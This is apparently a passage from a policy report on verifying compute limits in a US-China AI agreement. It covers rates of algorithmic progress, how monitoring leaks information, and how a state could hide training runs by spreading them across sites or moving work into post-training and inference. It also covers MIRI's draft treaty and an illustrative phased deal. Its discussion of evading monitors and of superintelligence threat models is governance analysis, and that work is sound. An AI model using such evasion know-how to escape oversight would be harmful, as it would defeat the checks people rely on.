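| 1.8 times | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 216 | 1.3 years |

The rate of 3 comes from research by Epoch AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. The 95 per cent range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slow end of that range and almost 150 at the fast end.

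A rate of 6 is just beyond the fast end of that range, but METR's findings at Anthropic make it plausible. Suppose more compute and better algorithms had each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, with algorithms improving 3-fold a year. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, so algorithms must account for it. If overall progress is now 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, algorithms must be improving almost 6-fold a year. If it is twice as fast, METR's central estimate, they must be improving 27-fold a year, which would weaken a fixed limit as much in one year as the usual rate would in three.

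The figure of 27 could be far off, because it assumes an equal split and because a benchmark score doesn't convert precisely into compute. It also describes only one company, whose methods may take time to reach others. Still, a government planning for only 3 times a year would be relying on data that end in 2023.

Chips improve as well. A training run on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 13 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. If algorithms also become 3 times as efficient each year, training a model of the same ability would draw about 120 kilowatts after three years, roughly what a hundred American homes use. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, it would draw about 15 kilowatts, roughly what a dozen homes use. A satellite would be very unlikely to find either site.

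How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. If governments fear a specific ability, such as helping terrorists make a pathogen, the danger arises as soon as a run under the limit can produce that ability, unless defences have improved by then. If they mainly fear that a rival will get far ahead, the decay matters less, because both sides benefit from better algorithms. Daley has the second purpose in mind, and his proposed rule gives warning of large runs without trying to cap ability.

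### When better monitoring narrows the room for agreement

Daley doubts that faster development of tools would be enough, because software that makes monitoring better also makes it more revealing. Suppose a data centre reports only its total chip use at regular intervals. Over several months, an analyst might work out from the totals when a laboratory starts and finishes its experiments. Patterns of chip failures might show how reliable the country's computing is. Satellite images, job advertisements and published papers would provide more information. The analyst can also keep the data and study it again years later with better software.

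In Daley's account, each side's reaction makes the other's worse. When the inspected state holds back data, the monitor becomes less certain and asks for more access. The inspected state then judges the request by the most damaging thing the data might reveal. Meanwhile, opponents of the agreement in the monitoring country use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which require still more access.

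In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible only if the inspected state will allow at least as much access as the monitor needs to detect cheating. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the monitor needs 40 units of access and the inspected state will allow up to 50. Better software then reduces the need to 25. If the inspected state fears the same software and now allows only 20, a deal is no longer possible. If it still allows 45, the range of access acceptable to both sides doubles from 10 units to 20. Daley gives no evidence about which level usually falls faster.

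Daley's argument is probably stronger against power sensors and detailed logs than against hashes. Better analysis won't recover a file from its hash if the cryptography holds, but future programs may extract more from a detailed recording of a chip's electric current than today's programs can.

Anthropic's work with METR shows that secrecy causes difficulties even between parties on good terms. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers have to trust METR under that arrangement, and Washington and Beijing have no equivalent body that they both trust.

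Daley wants technical teams to measure what each tool leaks, including after repeated requests. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks but did not test the method against a hostile state. He also proposes that both sides agree in advance on how to test claims that somebody could cheat. If an opponent objected that a hidden run was possible, experts could then estimate how likely and how expensive it would be. He expects these measures to slow the cycle of mistrust without ending it.

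### Whether large runs stay visible

Despite these worries, Daley thinks compute is reasonable to monitor for now, because a large training run is fairly visible and produces evidence before the model is finished. A warning would come too late once a developer has trained and copied the model.

The argument is strongest for the largest runs. Honest developers prefer a few big data centres, but Scher and Thiergart expect that under a limit, a cheater would spread a run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. The visibility of today's runs is therefore weak evidence of how easily monitors could find a secret one.

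Developers can also now make AI more capable without a visible training run. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering, and the same model can often solve harder problems when allowed more steps. The extra steps use compute after training, so a limit on training runs doesn't cover them. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares this growth in capacity for running AI agents with 2.6× growth in raw compute. If a developer's capacity grew 4.6 times a year, after two years it could let one model do about 21 times as much work on each answer, for the same number of answers.

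This weakens a training limit but doesn't make monitoring useless. Chips used to run models sit in the same data centres as those used for training and also draw power, so chip counts cover both uses. But total compute doesn't show whether a few researchers are running a model for a long time or a company is serving millions of customers. A rule that distinguished between the two would require checks on how operators use their chips, and the tools for those checks are among the least mature.

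Training after the main run creates a similar gap. Developers improve reasoning ability by rewarding a model for correct answers, and this can take a lot of compute. If a treaty counted only the main run, a developer could move work into the later stage. Developers could also split one long run into several short ones, each starting from the model the last one produced. Scher and Thiergart suggest asking a developer to prove that a run started from random numbers. A simpler rule would count all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors, but the verifier would then need reliable records of those predecessors.

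### Using AI to build the tools faster

If AI speeds up research, it could also speed up verification research. Some of this work suits current models well because the results can be scored automatically. For example, a computer can score thousands of attempts at a program that detects hidden training in power recordings by checking how many test cases each one finds.

AI agents are less suited to other parts of the work, such as imagining how a government would cheat, deciding which attacks are realistic and judging whether a test was fair. METR's experience with AI-designed tests suggests that people will still do most of this. Agents' help with engineering is also uneven. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently.

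AI also can't do much to speed up manufacturing and diplomacy. Suppose a tool needs 8 months of software work and 16 months for making, installing and negotiating access to the equipment. If AI doubles the speed of the software work, the total falls from 24 months to 20, and even instant software work would only bring it down to 16.

Attackers can use the same AI assistance, as the Firefox test showed. Governments would gain an advantage mainly if they spent much more on AI-assisted testing of verification tools than a cheat spent on defeating them.

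### Slowing down first

Slowing AI development would give engineers more time to build verification tools, but rivals may refuse to slow down until they can check each other. A more precise slowdown also needs more verification.

A complete shutdown is the simplest restriction to check, because an inspector can see whether servers are unplugged. Scher and Thiergart note that a site's power use can provide much of the same evidence from outside. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily, argues that a pause today would probably require such shutdowns, backed by inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then let the data centres reopen for permitted work. The shutdowns would give both sides a strong commercial reason to finish the tools, but customers would lose services they rely on, so a government is unlikely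 to agree except in an emergency.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a gentler start, in which AI companies would regularly report how much compute they use for research that makes models more capable, for safety research and for customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the goal with a company that cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. They think a basic audit would fail against companies determined to cheat, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

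This seems more achievable than a treaty, because a government has legal power over its own companies. But the allowed error also matters more over time, because better algorithms get more work out of the hidden chip-hours. In the earlier example of a cluster with 24 million available chip-hours, an error of 6 per cent would hide 1.44 million. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, those hidden hours could do as much work after about two and a half years as the whole cluster could at the start. At 6 times a year, it would take about 19 months. Auditors would have to keep reducing the error to maintain the same protection.

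A slowdown would help with this problem if it also slowed algorithmic progress. Cutting the compute available for experiments should slow it somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. Algorithmic ideas also spread through published papers and the people who know them, so the rest of the world would continue to contribute to that progress.

### Lowering the limit as algorithms improve

The parties could also lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to allow the same level of ability. But the parties would have to agree on the rate of improvement each time they lowered the limit, and a state that has just made a breakthrough would rather not reveal it.

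The procedure for changing the rules must also be quick. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still largely work because the weapons have changed little. An unopposed change to those rules can take 14 months. In that time, a fixed AI limit would become 3.6 times looser at the slower rate and 8 times looser at the faster one.

A lower limit is also harder to monitor. If the original limit is ten times the smallest run that monitors can reliably detect, and their methods don't improve, the parties can keep tightening it for 2.1 years at the slower rate or 1.3 years at the faster one. After that, the limit would ban runs that monitors might not detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide that draw more than ten megawatts, while those above one megawatt number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Two years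 of tightening at the slower rate would mean monitoring the larger group. A register of chips therefore becomes more important as the limit falls, and satellite images become less useful.

Governments could instead limit the capabilities of AI models directly. According to Zvi, OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, which are models that haven't yet had their later training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). It would account for better algorithms as well as extra compute. But it would miss most of what reasoning models gain from later training, and another government would need access to the model to confirm the score.

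Daley proposes short cycles of testing and revision, which could start as parallel national or unofficial exercises. The seismologists who prepared the 1996 test ban took two decades, which he thinks is too long for AI governance.

### Signs that the gap is closing or widening

| What to watch | The gap is closing if | The gap is widening if |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining time for the tools | A new estimate is at least a year shorter than last year's | Experts keep saying "about five years" |
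| Scale of tests | Monitors run on thousands of chips against a hostile operator | Tests stay on a few racks that the builders control |
| Smallest run that monitors can find | It shrinks as fast as algorithms improve | It stays near 10,000 chips |
| Speed of AI progress | METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls back towards 1 | The estimate rises above 2, or METR can no longer measure it |
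| Scope of the rules | Agreements also count later training and the compute used for answers | Only the main training run counts |
| Evidence from companies | Auditors can publish what they found | Companies redact the most useful parts |

Some of these signs will be visible soon. If the Chip Security Act brings in location checks by mid-2027, they will have arrived within Scher and Thiergart's range of two to four years.

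The companies that signed the White House accord have earlier deadlines. They agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They only "aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by the end of January to review compliance. These commitments do not involve China or limit training, but auditors who gain experience inside American companies would be able to show which records are reliable and how much those records reveal.

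## Drafting a phased AI agreement

The White House accord may soon put auditors inside American AI companies, but neither the United States nor China is obliged to let the other check anything. Several groups have published plans to change this, ranging from a complete draft treaty to an agenda for one meeting. They disagree most about whether the first step should be binding.

### MIRI's draft treaty

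The most demanding plan comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until it can be built safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries.

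The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict, since 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach it in about 28 hours. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100-class chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

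The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues argue that without this, the compute needed to reach a given ability would keep falling until ordinary computers were enough. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

Because no government is ready to sign this, an appendix describes six stages that could lead to it:

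1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. Officials open secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems, with the hardware and data centres behind them. They also give notice of very large training runs.
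3. They negotiate the limits and test methods of checking chip use.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on the remaining problems, such as how to make a superintelligent system do what people intend.
6. Superintelligence is built with those solutions in place.

Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They give the stages no dates and no criteria for moving to the next, and expect governments to go further as political will grows. They also reverse the order used for the 1974 test limit, because the two countries would test the checking methods in Stage 3, before any ban on training began in Stage 4. That avoids years of unverifiable limits, but it leaves training unlimited until the tests are finished.

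The military promise that Bessent reported in November and the September incident channel cover parts of the first two stages, but neither government has promised to declare its chips or training runs to the other.

### Letting an agency update the checks

Under Article XIV, the treaty's upgrade clause, a technical body may change definitions and verification methods, but the Executive Council can veto these changes. The council's first members are the United States and China. Changes to the main text need the council's consensus, and a conference reviews the treaty every three years.

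If the council can veto a new method only when both governments agree, a tied vote in a two-country agreement would not block it. If either government can block it alone, the clause is little better than the consensus rule that slowed the introduction of digital cameras under Open Skies.

A second version of the draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article VII of this version lists six methods of checking chip use: inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, operators' declarations, and re-running declared work. The agency's Technical Secretariat may add others.

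Under If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the head of the secretariat proposes a change to a council of 15 states. The council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours, then votes by simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to pass a change, and either superpower could be outvoted. In an emergency, the head may change compute thresholds immediately for 30 days, but not verification methods.

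If the agency's tools aren't good enough for it to be sufficiently sure that chips are doing only permitted work, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Under the 1974 treaty, nothing happened while the verification rules were missing, so the parties lost nothing by delaying. Under this draft, the owner loses the use of the chips during any delay, which is a strong reason to help build a better monitor. But a government would have to accept that an international agency could close its data centres because the agency's own equipment was inadequate.

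The timetable is also very short. Each country would have 120 days to find all its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Scher and Thiergart allowed up to a year for a register of chips alone.

### Smaller first steps

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own rules for its own reasons and the two compare how they test models for dangerous abilities. Some tests for a dangerous ability could help a rival build it, so he favours sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability, such as a hypothetical change that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

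These exchanges would not verify anything. Sheehan thinks officials could still learn whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, because that is hard to fake in a long technical conversation. He also rules out trading safety measures for looser American chip controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession won't make AI safe. Keeping safety and chip controls separate may be hard, since the September talks on AI took place within the trade negotiations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before the trade truce's January deadline.

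In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the technology policy writers MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose even narrower talks, limited to a modest exchange of technical practices with nothing to negotiate. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting from a shared list of risks: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, and harm to society as a whole.

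The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted more from the same meetings. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September talks, lists five results to aim for:

- a "red phone" for urgent AI dangers
- a definition of a genuine security threat, narrow at first and wider later
- a working group on slowing AI development, with the date of its next meeting already set
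- a promise by both countries to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The governments have since announced the channel and a follow-up exchange, but they have not published a shared definition of a threat. That definition matters most for a phased agreement because it could later determine which events trigger a stricter phase.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has worked out the incident channel in more detail. In its paper *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose phasing in a standing dialogue in which the two countries would develop shared definitions, routinely exchange information, set procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the regular talks in which the two countries' armed forces discuss dangerous encounters at sea.

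In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier IAPS piece, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh argue that the existing hotlines are inadequate. They report that one defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that Chinese officials did not answer calls on another after the 1999 bombing of their embassy in Belgrade and a mid-air collision in 2001. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run a new channel and use it routinely, so that it works in a crisis. It would be voluntary and would exclude clearly hostile acts by either state.

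Their definition of an AI incident shows how hard the wording is. It covers events that endanger life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. A nationwide power failure would qualify, but it is less clear whether the break-in at Hugging Face would.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) rejects starting small. It argues that the two countries could slow AI development now by putting human inspectors inside each other's leading companies. The inspectors would read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, and question staff. The countries could add better instruments during the slowdown. Starting this way needs no new technology, but it needs far more access than the other plans.

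| Proposal | What it checks first | What moves it on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, data centres and large runs that governments disclose | Growing political will | An American and Chinese council, with a technical body |
| Sheehan | Nothing, though officials compare their tests | A judgement that the exchanges are not enough | Each government at home |
| Center for American Progress | Nothing until the two sides define a threat | A working group that meets regularly | Officials, advised by scientists and companies |
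| Godek and Elmgren | Nothing, though officials review incidents together | Planned phases | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups |
| AI Frontiers | Nearly everything inside the leading companies | A shock that makes both governments want a slowdown | The two governments and their inspectors |

All these plans need officials who understand the models and can make decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the shortage of such people the "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, most of the knowledge is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can't license or block a model. In April, the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days. China has no agency with clear power to evaluate the most advanced models. Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years,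 and to end up with several small arrangements instead of one treaty.

### An illustration in three phases

The agreement below is a made-up example that uses round numbers to keep the mechanism easy to follow. Its parties are the United States and China, and "chip" means an H100-class chip.

Phase 1 begins with declarations. Each government lists its large data centres and gives 30 days' notice of large training runs, counting later training as well as the main run. Each also promises not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, and to give notice of any serious incident within 72 hours. The existing channel would need more work to carry such notices, because public statements don't specify what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A joint testing body, half American and half Chinese,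 starts trials of monitoring equipment on the first day.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned date | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2030 |
| Limit | No undeclared site above 10,000 chips or run above 10^26 operations | No undeclared site above 1,000 chips or run above 3.3 × 10^25 | No undeclared site above 100 chips or run above 3.7 × 10^24, and no run larger than the largest already declared |
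| Means of checking | Satellites and other national means | Visits and chip counts | Monitoring devices that have passed joint tests |
| Entry test | Both countries require companies to report runs and incidents, and exchange first lists | In two trial visits to each country, the count matches the list within 1 per cent | A device catches all 60 hidden runs that a hostile team stages on at least 1,000 chips, and stays within agreed limits on false alarms and leaked data |
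| Lowest threshold a review may set | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| If the test is missed | Incident notices start alone | Phase 1 lapses on 1 July 2029 unless both governments renew it | Resident inspectors live at every site above 10,000 chips until a device passes |

The thresholds depend on what each verification method could detect. Ten thousand chips perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days, and satellites have a fair chance of spotting a site that big. In Phase 2, a chip register, checked by site visits, would extend coverage to sites with 1,000 chips, which perform 10^25 operations in the same time. A hundred chips perform only 10^24, but many such sites could work together on one run, so the parties would need devices that monitor network traffic before they could set the threshold that low.

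Every July the threshold falls to a third of its previous value to account for improvements in algorithms, unless the joint body publishes a better estimate. It can't fall below the lowest level that the current phase's verification methods can check.

The pass mark for the device is strict because a monitor must work against an opponent trying to evade it. A device that misses one hidden run in 20 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 60 and passing, while one that misses one in a thousand would have a 94 per cent chance. The body doesn't vote on a device that passes, so neither government can block it as the United States briefly blocked a Russian aircraft under Open Skies.

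The consequences of missing a test should make delay unattractive. If resident inspectors stay until a device is approved, a host that worries about spies has a reason not to delay, because inspectors overhear conversations and see who comes and goes, while a device reports only what it was built to report. The incident notices are in a separate document that doesn't lapse, so a dispute over data centres wouldn't close the emergency line.

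### The same schedule with late tools

The table compares two schedules, assuming that both governments accept visits on time and that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. The devices pass their tests in July 2030 on the early schedule and two years later on the late one. Runs below the threshold don't have to be declared. The last column shows how much more a run just below the late schedule's threshold could achieve than one just below the threshold at the start.

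| July of | Threshold that allows the same ability as in 2027 | Threshold, devices on time | Threshold, devices two years late | Gain for an undeclared run, devices late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 2.7 |
| 2031 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 8.1 |
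| 2032 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25, then 10^24 | 24, then 2.4 |

If the devices arrive on time, the agreement stays on schedule for four years. If they are late, it stalls at the July 2030 review, when the threshold should fall below 10^25 but visits are not enough to check runs that small. The largest runs also remain uncapped for two more years.

The resident inspectors could see what the big sites were doing, but the growing gap in verification is at small ones. It would also be hard to recruit enough of them. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, and at that rate fifty data centres would need 1,500 inspectors, about fifteen times as many as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has.

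If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the schedule fails even if the tools arrive on time. The threshold reaches the Phase 2 minimum about 15 months after the start. By July 2030, an undeclared run could achieve about 22 times as much as at the start. The devices would cut this to about 2 times, but it would rise to 13 times a year later. Keeping pace would take a new phase about every 15 months, each able to detect runs a tenth the size of those the previous phase could detect.

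Phase 2 needs no new technology, but it could stall because both governments must agree to site visits. The planned date falls four months before a US presidential election, and the winner would have to carry out Phase 3. The Iran deal also left its most durable steps to later governments. If either side refused the visits, Phase 1 would lapse in July 2029, and only the incident notices would remain.

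### Why a government might refuse

The country in the lead has the most obvious reason to resist an agreement. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, but they argue that the lead was short anyway. In 2025 they thought a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused alone. They also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should outweigh the loss of the lead. That argument will persuade only governments that believe the figure.

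The Center for American Progress argues, without relying on the risk of extinction, that Beijing probably fears a badly controlled American model more than a badly controlled Chinese one, and that both governments would suffer if an AI system attacked power grids or banks. It also notes that Bessent's objection, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", might weaken if China were willing to pause. In the illustration, Phase 1 requires little of the leader beyond revealing when it trains its largest models. The cap in Phase 3 requires much more, because the follower could keep growing until it matched the leader's largest run, so a leader might sign the first phase and find reasons to stop before the third.

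It is also hard to get parties to consent to verification tools that don't exist yet. Iran's advance consent is a weak precedent, because the deal already named the most important tool. MIRI's two drafts would let an agency add methods that nobody has invented. The online version tries to reassure governments by treating sensitive sites differently and limiting each method to the information it needs. AI Frontiers avoids the problem by relying on human inspectors, and argues that they would reveal little that spies and departing employees don't already. That may be true of commercial secrets, but it is a poor argument for a data centre that also does military work. In the illustration, the parties consent only to devices that meet pass marks agreed in advance, including one for how much information a device leaks. A device could still leak something the test didn't measure.

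A weak agreement could also take the place of a strong one. *If Anyone Builds It* advises against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more invasive checks. The AI Futures Project forecasts that companies could replace their human researchers with AI in 2027, when the illustrative agreement would barely have started.

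Those who favour modest steps reply that nothing larger is available, and that larger systems have grown from such steps. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* makes a version of this argument, citing civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as regimes that began with narrow, practical measures. These all succeeded, so they don't show how often a narrow start stays narrow. Sheehan says his approach may prove insufficient and that the two countries would then need to adapt quickly, but he doesn't say how they would know when. One answer is an expiry date for Phase 1, which would prevent either government from pointing to the declarations indefinitely but would risk losing them altogether.

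The last worry is that governments or inspectors would abuse the system. MIRI's treaty would track chips, monitor training and interview researchers. Thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could use this system to oppress people. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people could end up with unrivalled power. They suggest shared control, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. The online draft also requires the agency to keep what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

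The comparison assumes that superintelligence is close. A government that doubts this will see a large surveillance system and little benefit. The inspectorate in the illustration is smaller, with no power over researchers and no right to switch off chips. It would still hold a list of every large AI site in both countries, which an air force could use to choose targets. Satellites can already find the biggest sites, so the list would mostly add danger for the smaller ones that Phases 2 and 3 would bring in.
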